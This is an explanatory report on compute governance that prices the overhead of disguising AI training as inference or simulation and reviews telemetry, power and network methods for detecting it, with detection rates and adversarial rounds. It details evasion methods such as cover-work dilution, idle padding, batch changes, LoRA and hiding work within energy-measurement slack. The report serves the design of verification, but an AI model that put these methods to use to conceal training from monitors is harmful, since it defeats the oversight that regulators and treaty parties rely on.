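# The compute cost of disguising AI training as inference or scientific computing

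## Why training might be disguised and what a verifier can observe

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips used to build and run it. These chips, called accelerators, are easier for a government to track than algorithms or datasets because they are expensive and specialized, only a handful of companies make them, and large AI projects use thousands at once. Several proposals would cap or forbid the training of large AI models but still allow the same chips to be used for other work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model or simulating the climate.

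Such a rule gives anyone who still wants to train a reason to make the training look like permitted work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses the computer security term "covert adversary" for this kind of party, which may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can keep looking compliant. In this report, the operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks what the chips are doing. Disguising training takes the operator extra chips or time, and the verifier still catches it some of the time. Whether a limit on training can hold depends on the size of that overhead and the chance of detection.

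### What the chips do

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers used in these calculations are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. In a forward pass, the chips run a batch of input (for text, a sequence of word fragments called tokens) through the network to produce an output. Inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, consists only of forward passes and does not change the weights.

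Training starts with the same forward pass and goes on from there. A loss function condenses the error of the output into one number, the loss. The backward pass then runs through the network in the opposite direction and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight changed a little. Last comes the optimizer update, which moves the weights a small step so as to lower the loss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the cycle in a form against which a verifier could check an operator's code. Slightly simplified, it reads:

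gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Xᵢ is the i-th batch of data, Wᵢ the weights at that step, L the loss and gᵢ the gradient. The update rule u is a simple function of the newest gradient and the earlier ones. The common optimizers fit this pattern. Inference has no equivalent of the second line.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical constraint on every disguise, because an operator can spread the extra energy over time, or train less, but cannot remove it and still update the weights. However, the threefold ratio holds per token, and a power meter measures only energy. A chip that serves users at full load all day may use as much energy as a chip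 that trains all day, and a verifier who knows only the day's total cannot tell them apart.

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them into shards, one per chip. During training, the chips have to synchronize in every cycle, exchanging results so that each computes with the latest weights. In a big run, hundreds or thousands of chips repeat this cycle of computing and exchanging data about once a second for weeks or months. This rhythm, called the iteration cadence, can be visible in both power draw and network traffic. Inference on a large model may also use several chips, but it needs far less bandwidth between them.

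Scientific computing covers simulations of climate, fluids, molecules or orbiting bodies. These programs have no loss or optimizer update, but they do heavy arithmetic in regular time steps and, when they run on many chips, exchange data regularly. Some of them therefore look more like training from the outside than inference does.

### Rules that restrict training and permit the rest

In 2023, Shavit proposed a scheme for verifying large training runs. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, would record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips, and the operator would have to produce the record of a training run that leads to the fingerprinted weights. But accelerators also run climate models and other heavy computations, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to determine whether a chip is training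 a network or doing an exempt job. Inference looked easier, because inspectors could check the weights of a model in use by much the same method. Until someone found a general way to tell training from exempt work, some chips would have to run without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator submitted to the scheme.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws the sharpest line between training and inference. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic).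 Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Running existing models would remain legal. The ceiling is below the training compute of models already public in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for which the paper cites an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would take about a week. A disguise that made training ten times slower would extend that to about ten weeks, a delay a determined operator might well accept.

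Monitors of declared chips therefore first have to determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance with the methods it has, the chips must be turned off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Poor classification would thus mean that honest operators lose the use the treaty is meant to preserve. The treaty permits running existing models because of a judgment, made in August 2025, that they did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to speed up progress toward superintelligence by much. Scher and colleagues accept that inference would also need controls if models became more dangerous.

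MIRI's *Summary* of its November 2024 study of verification explains that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a state that claims to use its chips only for inference needs a way to support that claim. One remedy MIRI lists is classifying workloads by power draw, bandwidth and other outward signs, but it concedes that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against cheating.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, consider a broader set of rules that cover deploying AI as well as developing it. In their framework, the operator declares every large workload, and the verifier checks that the declarations are true and that the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing that took place. Under a rule on development alone, the verifier would not need to know which model answered which question, only how much of the computing went into development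 and how much into everything else. The narrower rule is less intrusive, but verifying it depends almost entirely on telling development apart from other work.

Some proposals would regulate the use of AI as well as its training, so an operator would gain less by disguising training as large-scale inference. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, proposes an international agency that would oversee both the training and the running of AI, with limits on computation for its signatories.

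### Cloud tenants and hardware owners

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of operator. One is a cloud tenant, who rents time on someone else's accelerators. The tenant chooses which programs run but does not control the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) or the hardware. The natural verifier is the cloud company, acting for itself or for a regulator. A tenant can also split one run among several cloud companies to keep each part under a reporting threshold. For example, a U.S. executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025. Other researchers have argued that a government could detect such splitting, but they assume that each company can recognize training on its own machines.

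A hardware owner controls all the software, the schedule of work and the building. Its verifier is an outsider, perhaps a national regulator or a rival state. Shavit says hardware security specialists generally believe that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its built-in protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find afterward, especially if the packaging shows signs of tampering. Inspections therefore remain part of the scheme even where chips send in their own records.

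The tenant is in principle the easier adversary for a verifier. Both kinds of operator still have to spend compute on the backward pass, and Rahman and Tajdari expect disguises that work for one to work reasonably well for the other.

### Where the verifier can measure, and whose word counts

On-chip telemetry comes from sensors and counters inside the accelerator. On NVIDIA chips, Rahman and Tajdari use a software library called NVML to collect nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the chip. Collecting them does not measurably slow the work and discloses no code, data or weights. Finer measurements slow the work substantially. One monitoring system they cite uses a profiling tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

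With a cloud tenant, the verifier has to trust the cloud company, whose machine reads the counters. With a hardware owner, the same readings pass through a machine that the suspect controls, and the verifier is in effect taking the operator's word. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three safeguards:

- A tamper-resistant reading path takes the values from a place that the operator's software cannot reach, such as a protected area at the boundary of the chip's firmware. Without it, an operator with full control of the software could return invented numbers.
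- A signed channel carries the readings to the verifier under a cryptographic key that is rooted in the hardware. Nobody along the way can then substitute the readings of a genuine inference job. Each message also needs a number that is valid only once, which keeps out old recordings of innocent work.
- Attested monitoring software comes with proof, from the hardware, of exactly which program does the monitoring. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

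With these in place, the verifier no longer has to trust the operator, but it does have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Manufacturers typically cannot repair a flaw in the hardware once they have sold the chip. The United States or China may also distrust the other's suppliers. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, expect it to take two to five more years to develop chip safeguards that could withstand a state cheating in secret.

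An external power probe measures the electricity that flows into a chip or a server. The reading does not pass through the chip's software, so forged counter values cannot affect it. The verifier must still trust the probe, the people who installed it and the seal around it, while the operator worries that a foreign device in the data center could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides have vetted, in enclosures that show tampering, with random samples taken for inspection. They also note that to measure each accelerator precisely, engineers may have to alter the server and insert a part between every chip and its power supply, thousands of times over. One meter per server is easier to fit, but it also picks up the ordinary processors and other equipment. Power is also an imprecise measure of work, because a chip's useful share of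 its peak speed can be anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent.

A facility power meter measures electricity where it enters the data center. A few standard meters may suffice, and the verifier can own them or rely on the utility's. Their weakness is that they miss any supply that bypasses them, so inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Baker and colleagues would also check the readings against the cooling equipment and the building's heat output. A facility meter measures the combined power use of every chip, fan and pump on the site, so it can reveal a training job on a small share of the chips only if that job's power use stands out from the rest.

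The remaining source is network traffic, which a verifier can sample with a tap on the cables between servers or between individual chips. As with the probe, both sides must vet the tap to trust it. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the operator's key to read it. Covering all the links between chips would require redesigned hardware.

The off-chip channels all infer the work from its outward effects, which leaves a margin of error. Baker and colleagues think these channels are best suited to rules under which a relatively small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern. They are most useful when combined with telemetry, because an operator who forges the chip's own readings then has to make them match measurements from a probe that someone else holds.

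### Detection rates and false alarms

On any channel, a detector takes a stretch of readings, called a window, and either flags it as training or does not. The detection rate is the share of windows containing training that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of windows containing only permitted work that it flags. Both rates can also be defined for whole runs.

Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 windows, of which 50 contain disguised training and 950 contain permitted work. The detector flags 45 of the 50, a detection rate of 90 percent, and 19 of the 950, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Of the 64 flags, 19 (30 percent) fall on innocent operators. If only 5 of the 1,000 windows contained training, about four in five of the same detector's flags would be false. Accuracy, the share of all windows labeled correctly, is a poor guide here because a detector that never flagged anything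 would score 95 percent on the original 1,000.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a probability of training, and the verifier chooses the probability at which to raise a flag. Lowering this threshold catches more training but also causes more false alarms. An inspector looking for a secret run would set it low and accept the false alarms, while a cloud company that does not want to accuse paying customers would set it higher. With 30-second windows, each chip yields 2,880 windows a day, so even a 2 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 58 false alarms per chip per day. A verifier would therefore have to act on patterns over many windows. Those windows are not independent tests, however, because a disguise that fools the detector once will probably fool it again a minute later.

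A detection rate also depends on which disguises the detector was trained on. A held-out strategy is a disguise that researchers exclude from the detector's training data and then use to test the detector. Rahman and Tajdari hold out each family of disguises in turn, training the detector on ordinary workloads and all the other families, then testing it on the missing one. If the 50 training windows in the example used a held-out disguise, the 90 percent is some evidence of how well the detector would catch an operator who invents a new one. If the detector had already learned from that disguise, even 100 percent would be little evidence of this. The held-out test is still easier than real detection, because the same people devised all the disguises, and an operator with more time and money may devise one that resembles none of them.

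## How the overhead is calculated

Disguising training can increase the compute required in four ways. Cover work, meaning permitted computation run alongside the training, takes up chip time. Padding leaves the chips idle or sends data that the training does not need. Both slow the run down. Some disguises change the batch structure, meaning how much data the run processes between weight updates. This may leave the speed unchanged, but it can reduce what the model learns from each token, so the model needs more tokens to reach the same quality. Other disguises restrict the run to operations that permitted workloads also use, so the operator gives up part of what ordinary training can do.

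### Converting one published figure into another

Studies of disguised training print its cost as a percentage, but the percentages measure different things. Let r₀ be the normal training speed in tokens per second and r the speed under the disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured disguises on a single accelerator and report the throughput penalty, the fraction of normal speed that is lost:

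p = 1 − r/r₀

Only real training tokens count toward r, so tokens that the chip processes as cover work do not flatter the result. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use the throughput cost instead, which is the extra time per trained token:

c = r₀/r − 1 = p/(1 − p)

A run that slows from 100 tokens per second to 50 has a throughput penalty of 50 percent and a throughput cost of 100 percent. The two are nearly equal for small losses (a 1 percent penalty is a 1.01 percent cost), but the penalty cannot exceed 100 percent, while the cost has no upper limit.

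Neither figure includes the effect of slower learning. Kimpson and colleagues measure this with a learning cost, written ℓ here, which is the number of extra tokens a disguised run needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary run, as a fraction of the tokens the ordinary run needs. They trained a small language model on 400 million tokens under each disguise, then worked out how many tokens an ordinary run needed to reach the same final loss. For example, a learning cost of 93 percent means that the ordinary run needed about 207 million tokens.

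The compute multiplier M is the total compute of the disguised run divided by that of an undisguised run with the same result. It combines the other figures:

M = (1 + c)(1 + ℓ) = (1 + ℓ)/(1 − p)

Losses in throughput and in learning multiply because the extra tokens also run at the reduced speed. If the disguise cuts throughput by 40 percent and the model needs 50 percent more tokens to learn the same amount, the compute multiplier is 1.5/0.6 = 2.5. This is 150 percent more compute, whereas adding the two percentages would give 90 percent.

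The table converts five published figures to the same scale. Two are the lowest and highest penalties that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, and the other three come from Kimpson and colleagues.

| Figure as printed | What it measures | Same cost as a throughput penalty of | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.1% | throughput penalty | 28.1% | 1.39 |
| 69.3% | throughput penalty | 69.3% | 3.26 |
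| 159% | throughput cost | 61% | 2.59 |
| 93% | learning cost | 48% | 1.93 |
| 267% | learning cost | 73% | 3.67 |

A run with a 69.3 percent penalty uses far more compute than one reported as using "93 percent more compute," although the printed number is smaller. Both scales can appear in the same paper. Kimpson and colleagues give throughput overheads of 159 and 356 percent for two of their own disguises and, in the next paragraph, cite Gargiulo and Kulp's results as a loss of 28 to 69 percent of throughput. On the scale Kimpson and colleagues use for their own disguises, that range is 39 to 226 percent.

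The practical effect of a multiplier depends on how large the hidden run is. Without disguise, 1,600 H100s would reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in a week. At a multiplier of 3.26, the same run would take a little over three weeks, and the operator would need about 5,200 chips to finish it in one week. An operator with a large inference business might barely notice the extra time or chips. A developer whose normal training run already uses every chip it can buy would have no spare chips to cover the overhead.

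### Padding

For idle time, the throughput cost is the time added to each iteration divided by the time the chips spend working. If an iteration takes 0.8 seconds of work and the operator adds 0.2 seconds of waiting, the throughput cost is 25 percent and the throughput penalty is 20 percent. Needless communication reduces throughput as much as idle time does if the chips wait for it, and less if they can keep computing.

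Irregular padding adds more overhead than this example suggests. Pauses can only lengthen an iteration, so an operator who wants iteration times to vary above and below an average has to slow the whole run first. Kimpson and colleagues count that slowdown as overhead, which is one reason the overhead of their idle-time disguises reaches well above 100 percent.

### Cover work and what it earns

Let s be the share of chip time that goes to training, with cover work filling the rest. The run then trains at a fraction s of its normal speed, so the throughput penalty is 1 − s, the overhead is

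(1 − s)/s

and the multiplier is 1/s. At a training share of one half, the operator spends as much chip time on cover work as on training. At one quarter it spends three times as much, and at one tenth nine times as much. The formula assumes that switching between the two kinds of work costs nothing, so it gives a minimum. Kimpson and colleagues simulated dilution at facility level but did not run it on hardware, and they attach no cost to it.

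In money, dilution can be much cheaper, because cover work may be work that somebody pays for. If sales recover a fraction v of what the cover work costs to run, the net overhead, relative to the cost of the training itself, is

(1 − v)(1 − s)/s

At a training share of one quarter, the chip-time overhead is 300 percent. If sales recover 80 percent of the cost of the cover work, the net overhead in money is 0.2 × 3, or 60 percent. If sales recover the full cost, the net overhead is zero, and if nobody buys the output, v is zero and the operator bears the full overhead. Sales do not reduce the number of chips occupied, however. A job that would fill 1,600 chips for a week still takes 6,400 chip-weeks, and 4,800 of them have to go to work that customers want. The operator's real demand for inference or simulation and the number of chips it can get therefore limit this kind of dilution.

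Rahman and Tajdari conclude that, if telemetry is trustworthy, the operator can disguise training only through dilution and idle padding, which they call economically unviable at frontier scale. This is their judgment, as they did not measure a throughput penalty. It is plausible for the largest runs, where a multiplier of four would mean obtaining four times as many scarce chips. It is much less plausible for a run near a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, especially if the operator is a cloud company or AI developer with thousands of accelerators already serving paying customers.

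### Batch structure

During training, the chips estimate the gradient from a batch of examples. The estimate contains random error because it depends on which examples are in the batch. Larger batches average out more of this error, but once the estimate almost equals the true gradient, enlarging the batch further adds computation but hardly any progress.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula that a verifier can use to price a disguise. They define the gradient noise scale, N, as roughly the batch size at which the random error in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. With a batch of B examples and a suitably tuned step size, one update achieves this fraction of the largest improvement possible in a single update:

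B/(B + N)

The number of updates needed to reach a given loss is therefore proportional to (B + N)/B. Each update uses B examples, so the number of examples needed is proportional to B + N. An operator who moves from batch size B₀ to a larger size B₁ incurs a learning cost of

ℓ = (B₁ + N)/(B₀ + N) − 1

If the noise scale is 1,000 examples and an ordinary run also uses batches of 1,000, the run is at what McCandlish and colleagues call the critical batch size. It already uses twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of updates. If the operator quadruples the batch to 4,000 to make weight updates less frequent, the number of examples needed rises by 150 percent, in the ratio 5,000 to 2,000. The total number of updates falls by only 37.5 percent, because each update makes less progress per example. With a noise scale of 10,000, the same change would increase the examples needed by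 27 percent.

Varying the batch size between updates slows learning even when the average size stays the same. An update achieves a fraction B/(B + N) of the maximum progress, where B is the batch size and N is the noise scale. This fraction rises steeply for small batches and flattens for large ones, so the large batches add less progress than the small ones lose. At a noise scale of 1,000, a steady batch of 1,000 achieves half the maximum progress per update. If half the updates used 200 examples and half used 1,800, the average would drop to about 40 percent, and the run would need roughly a quarter more data. Kimpson and colleagues applied the same model to a disguise that varies the work in each iteration. The predicted learning overhead rose from 53 to 184 percent as the assumed noise scale went from high to low.

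An overhead measured on one model does not carry over directly to another. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale grows as the loss falls during training and tends to be larger for harder tasks. By the formula, oversized batches waste less compute when the noise scale is larger, so a frontier run might have a lower overhead than a small experiment suggests. But developers of large models already have reason to push the batch size toward the noise scale, because larger batches let them spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. Increasing the batch size further from there adds a lot of overhead. The overhead therefore depends on the ratio of the operator's normal batch size to the noise scale, which the verifier may not know.

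The model is approximate. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge "many unfounded assumptions" in its derivation and justify the model by how well it fits. Across tasks that included image classification, a text dataset and the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. For at least one disguise, Kimpson and colleagues measured a learning overhead well above what the formula predicts.

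### Restricted operations

The optimizer update is the most distinctive operation in training, so an operator might try to shrink it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique for adjusting a finished model, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that LoRA trains so few weights that its optimizer update leaves only a brief trace.

No formula gives the overhead of restricting training to LoRA, and the throughput penalty is a misleading measure of it. LoRA is generally much faster than adjusting every weight, so by speed alone the restriction has a negative overhead. Gargiulo and Kulp measured throughput penalties of 34 to 69 percent, depending on the model, for LoRA mixed with inference, but they attribute these penalties to the inference. They compared against full fine-tuning, so the slowdown relative to plain LoRA would be larger.

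The main drawback of disguised LoRA is that it restricts what the model can learn. Gargiulo and Kulp describe this as reduced flexibility, because the operator can change only a limited set of parameters, and they suggest a disguise without this drawback as future work. Neither they nor Rahman and Tajdari, who also tested disguised LoRA, measured how much the restriction reduces learning. The effect may be close to zero for modest adjustments to an existing model. A new model starts from random weights, which are not worth freezing, so a restricted run might never reach the loss of an ordinary one. In that case, the extra compute needed to match ordinary training would not be finite, and neither would the overhead multiplier.

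Avoiding the backward pass is a more drastic restriction, and its overhead can be estimated from first principles. Using forward passes alone, an operator can nudge all the weights in one random direction and see how the loss changes, which gives the slope along that direction only. For a model with D weights, a gradient estimate built from one such probe has an expected squared error of about D times the squared length of the true gradient. In the simplest version of McCandlish and colleagues' model, the noise scale is then at least D examples, or at least a billion for a model with a billion weights. The backward pass computes the whole gradient with about as much compute as two forward passes.

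This figure is pessimistic because the simple calculation assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. If only a few directions matter, errors in the rest do little harm and the overhead is lower. The published evidence and this arithmetic leave a very wide range, from almost no overhead for light fine-tuning with LoRA to a prohibitive multiplier for training a large model from scratch without a backward pass, so a verifier should not assign one percentage to "restricted operations".

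### Does the energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari suggest that energy-based features may become more important as operators learn to defeat the other features, because no disguise can remove the extra energy that each training token takes. But to use that energy as evidence, the verifier needs to know the number of tokens, which a power meter does not record.

An accelerator that draws 700 watts around the clock uses about 60 million joules a day. If we assume for simplicity that inference takes 1 joule per token and training takes 3, the chip could have served 60 million tokens, trained on 20 million, or served 30 million and trained on 10 million. An energy meter can't distinguish these cases. If a trustworthy record shows that customers received only 30 million tokens, 30 million joules are unaccounted for, enough to train on 10 million tokens. That record has to come from a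 source other than the meter, such as network traffic, customers' own logs, or a sample of the declared work that the verifier reruns.

A token count is still not enough if the verifier does not know how much energy honest inference should use per token. If the verifier in this example had accepted anything up to 2 joules per served token, all the missing energy would have passed as inefficient inference. In general, a verifier that is unsure of the energy per served token by a factor of two can miss training on up to one token for every three the operator served.

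In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per arithmetic operation on an NVIDIA A100 accelerator varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. With the format held fixed, it still varied by a factor of two. The verifier must accept any total up to the most energy the declared work could have used, and the difference between that maximum and the energy it actually used is available for hidden computation.

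They express the room for hidden work as a fraction of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case, a perfect power meter and a check on the format cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times that capacity. The fraction can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a format that the chip runs faster. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once, so it probably overstates what a real operator could hide. In an experiment with matched energy use, though, hidden work did reach 0.41 of capacity.

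Additional checks and assumptions tighten the bound considerably. The verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy it should use. It can also assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, which use more energy per operation than the most energy-efficient arithmetic available. With all their restrictions in place, the bound falls to 0.059. One of these restrictions requires the verifier to observe the chip's clock speed, and they say no deployable method for doing so exists yet.

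If the 5.9 percent figure applied unchanged to a site with 100,000 H100s, it would amount to 5,900 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that it applies to whole facilities, and their numbers come from an older chip. The example only indicates how precise an energy audit would have to be under a low limit on training compute.

These calculations concern only total energy, so they do not show that a power trace is useless. Power draw during training also has a rhythm, which the total does not capture. Detectors that look at how power changes from moment to moment do not need to count tokens, but they lose the guarantee that Rahman and Tajdari hoped to get from energy, because an operator can change the rhythm without using less energy.

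### How small detection rates add up

A disguise that usually works may still fail over a long run. If a detector flags a fraction d of the windows that contain training, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n windows is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each window has a 10 percent chance of detection, independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection is 65 percent after 10 windows and 99 percent after 44. Kimpson and colleagues use five-minute windows for facility power, and at that length 44 windows take less than four hours.

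False alarms accumulate by the same formula. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window, an innocent facility has a 94 percent chance of at least one flag in the 288 windows of a day. A verifier therefore has to check for more flags than false alarms alone would produce. An innocent day yields about 3 flags on average, while a day of disguised training yields about 14 if the detector flags 5 percent of its windows. A verifier that raises the alarm at 11 or more flags a day would accuse an innocent operator on about one day in 5,000 and catch the disguised run on about 86 percent of days.

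As the detection rate d approaches the false-alarm rate f, the verifier needs far more windows. For the expected excess of flags to reach three times the normal random variation (three standard deviations), the number of windows must be about

n = 9f(1 − f)/(d − f)²

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, that is 891 windows, or about three days, if the detection rate is 2 percent, and about 89,000 windows, or ten months, if it is 1.1 percent.

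Overhead gives the verifier more chances to detect a disguised run. A run with a multiplier of 3 on the same chips takes three times as long, so the verifier gets three times as many windows. An operator who adds chips to keep to the original schedule exposes more chips instead. A disguise that lowers the detection rate by adding overhead therefore loses some of its advantage, unless it lowers the rate all the way to the false-alarm rate.

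These calculations are weakest in assuming that detections in different windows are independent. An average detection rate of 50 percent could mean that the detector flags each run in about half its windows, which would catch nearly every run within an hour. It could also mean that the detector flags half the runs in every window and never flags the rest, so that even a year of monitoring would catch only half. Real disguises fall somewhere between these extremes. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, where a run keeps the same basic rhythm all day, the detection rate for some disguised runs stays close to the false-alarm rate however long the verifier watches.

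### A 3 percent false-alarm rate on 10,000 chips

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the 30-second non-training windows in its main test. At that rate, a facility with 10,000 chips, all running permitted work, would get 306 false flags every 30 seconds, or about 880,000 a day.

If 100 of the chips were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them, since it caught 98.9 percent of training windows in the same test. It would also flag 303 chips that were not training, so three in four flags would be wrong despite a headline accuracy above 98 percent. On the held-out disguise that was hardest to detect, the classifier's detection rate was 42.6 percent. At that rate, it would correctly flag 43 chips, alongside the same 303 false flags.

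If the classifier's errors are independent, the verifier can avoid most false alarms by acting only when a chip is flagged six windows in a row. Across the whole facility, a chip doing permitted work would meet that rule only about once every six weeks, while an undisguised training chip would meet it within minutes. But a classifier tends to misclassify the same workloads repeatedly. If 3 percent of the permitted jobs look like training, about 300 chips would be flagged all day, and the verifier would need another way to clear them, such as inspecting the code or asking the operator to rerun the job under observation.

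The verifier can also count flags across the whole facility, which helps detect large training runs because they occupy many chips at once. Suppose 1,600 of the 10,000 chips train under a disguise that cuts the detection rate to 10 percent per window. No single flag is convincing, but the facility would show about 417 flags per window where 306 are normal. Random variation in that total is about 17 flags, so the excess would stand out in one window even if the verifier did not know which chips belonged to the run. This works only if the normal level is known and stable. If customers switched to a permitted workload that raised the false-alarm rate from 3.1 to 4.2 percent, the facility would show the same total without any hidden training.

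## Experiments with on-chip telemetry

The rates in the 10,000-chip example come from experiments in which Rahman and Tajdari built a training detector and then tried to defeat it. They ran 1,404 jobs on machines with one to eight NVIDIA chips. The nine chip models ranged from a laptop processor with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-center accelerator with 192 gigabytes. They recorded the nine NVML readings once a second during every job.

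Training accounted for 867 of the jobs, of which 446 were undisguised and 421 used some disguise. The undisguised jobs included training small image classifiers, LoRA fine-tuning, and training language models with 7 to 70 billion weights across several chips. Another 352 jobs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 were non-AI jobs: scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, and idle chips.

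The 1,404 jobs took about 65 hours of clock time, an average of less than three minutes each, while a run that a treaty would restrict lasts days or months. Much of a three-minute job is start-up, when memory fills and the chip warms, so some of the patterns in this data may be rare in the middle of a long run.

### How the classifier decides

Software splits each chip's readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 features, or summary numbers, for each window. Most are ordinary statistics of a single reading, such as its average, maximum and spread. Others describe change over time. Autocorrelation, for example, compares a reading with its value a few seconds earlier, and is high when the reading follows a regular cycle. Other features measure how steeply memory use rises and how often the chip switches between busy and idle.

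The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount, and ends in an estimate of how likely the workload is to be training. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the labeled data, and the forest averages their estimates. Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. It was 89.8 percent accurate, against 98.2 percent for the forest, so combinations of features must contain much of the evidence of training.

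The version they propose to deploy has two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI jobs from other work, because AI jobs tend to fill a lot of memory and keep the chip heavily loaded. The second separates training from inference among the jobs classified as AI. It drops the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, along with their minimums, maximums and ranges, and keeps the features that describe the shape and rhythm of the signals.

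Rahman and Tajdari give two reasons for dropping the levels. First, the same level means different things on different hardware, since 300 watts may be full load for one accelerator and less than half load for another. A classifier that relied on levels might learn the characteristics of particular chips and models and fail on new ones. Second, levels are easy to imitate. An operator could hold a chip's power at the level typical of an inference chip, but this would not help against a classifier that ignores levels. Rahman and Tajdari had also found that static measures were not enough, since about a third of 286 inference configurations fell within the range of training on a standard measure of computing intensity.

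This design weakens their argument that energy is the evidence an operator cannot remove. If stage two uses only shape and rhythm, as they describe it, a job's total energy does not help separate training from inference. That decision depends on patterns an operator can change without using less energy. Stage one still uses levels, so a training job that looked enough like a simulation could leave the process before stage two checked it for training.

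### Accuracy on familiar workloads

Across all nine chip models, the classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. The 98.9 percent detection rate and 3.06 percent false-alarm rate in the 10,000-chip example come from the same test. Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2 percent figure as a baseline without adversaries, but the test covered 1,396 runs and only 983 of their runs were undisguised, so the figure must include disguised training.

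No run contributed windows to both the training and test data. But most workloads ran several times, so the classifier had usually trained on another run of the same workload, and often of the same disguise. The 98.2 percent figure therefore mostly measures how well it recognizes workloads and disguises it has already seen. In a test that used only ordinary workloads and held out one at a time, average accuracy was 97.6 percent, which is a better guide to how it handles an honest customer's unfamiliar workload.

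Longer observation windows hardly improved accuracy, which was 98.15 percent with 5-second windows and stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from brief, random disturbances, longer windows should have removed many of them. This suggests that some workloads look like they belong to the wrong category.

The classifier transferred well to new hardware when trained on a variety of chips. Trained on eight of the nine chip models and tested on the ninth, it was more than 99 percent accurate on undisguised work. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-center chips often fell below 50 percent. A verifier could therefore use the classifier on a new NVIDIA accelerator without first collecting training data from it, if the verifier already had readings from several similar chips.

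### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of tests. In each round, they designed disguises aimed at the weaknesses of the current classifier, measured how many evaded it, and retrained it with examples of the new disguises. By the end they had 20 families of disguise, some with several variants.

For each round, the table gives the existing classifier's detection rate when first tested on the new disguises and the held-out rate after retraining. Each range runs from the hardest disguise to detect to the easiest.

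| Round | New disguises | Existing classifier | After retraining, disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes in how hard or how steadily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Lower memory use, imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training presented as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Idle time, combined disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Altered communication between chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
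| 5 | Disguises built with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on a disguise, it detected that disguise 100 percent of the time in every round, so examples are very valuable to a verifier. In the experiments, the verifier received labeled examples of every new disguise as soon as the round ended. A real verifier would have to invent the disguise first, or learn about it from an inspection or an informant.

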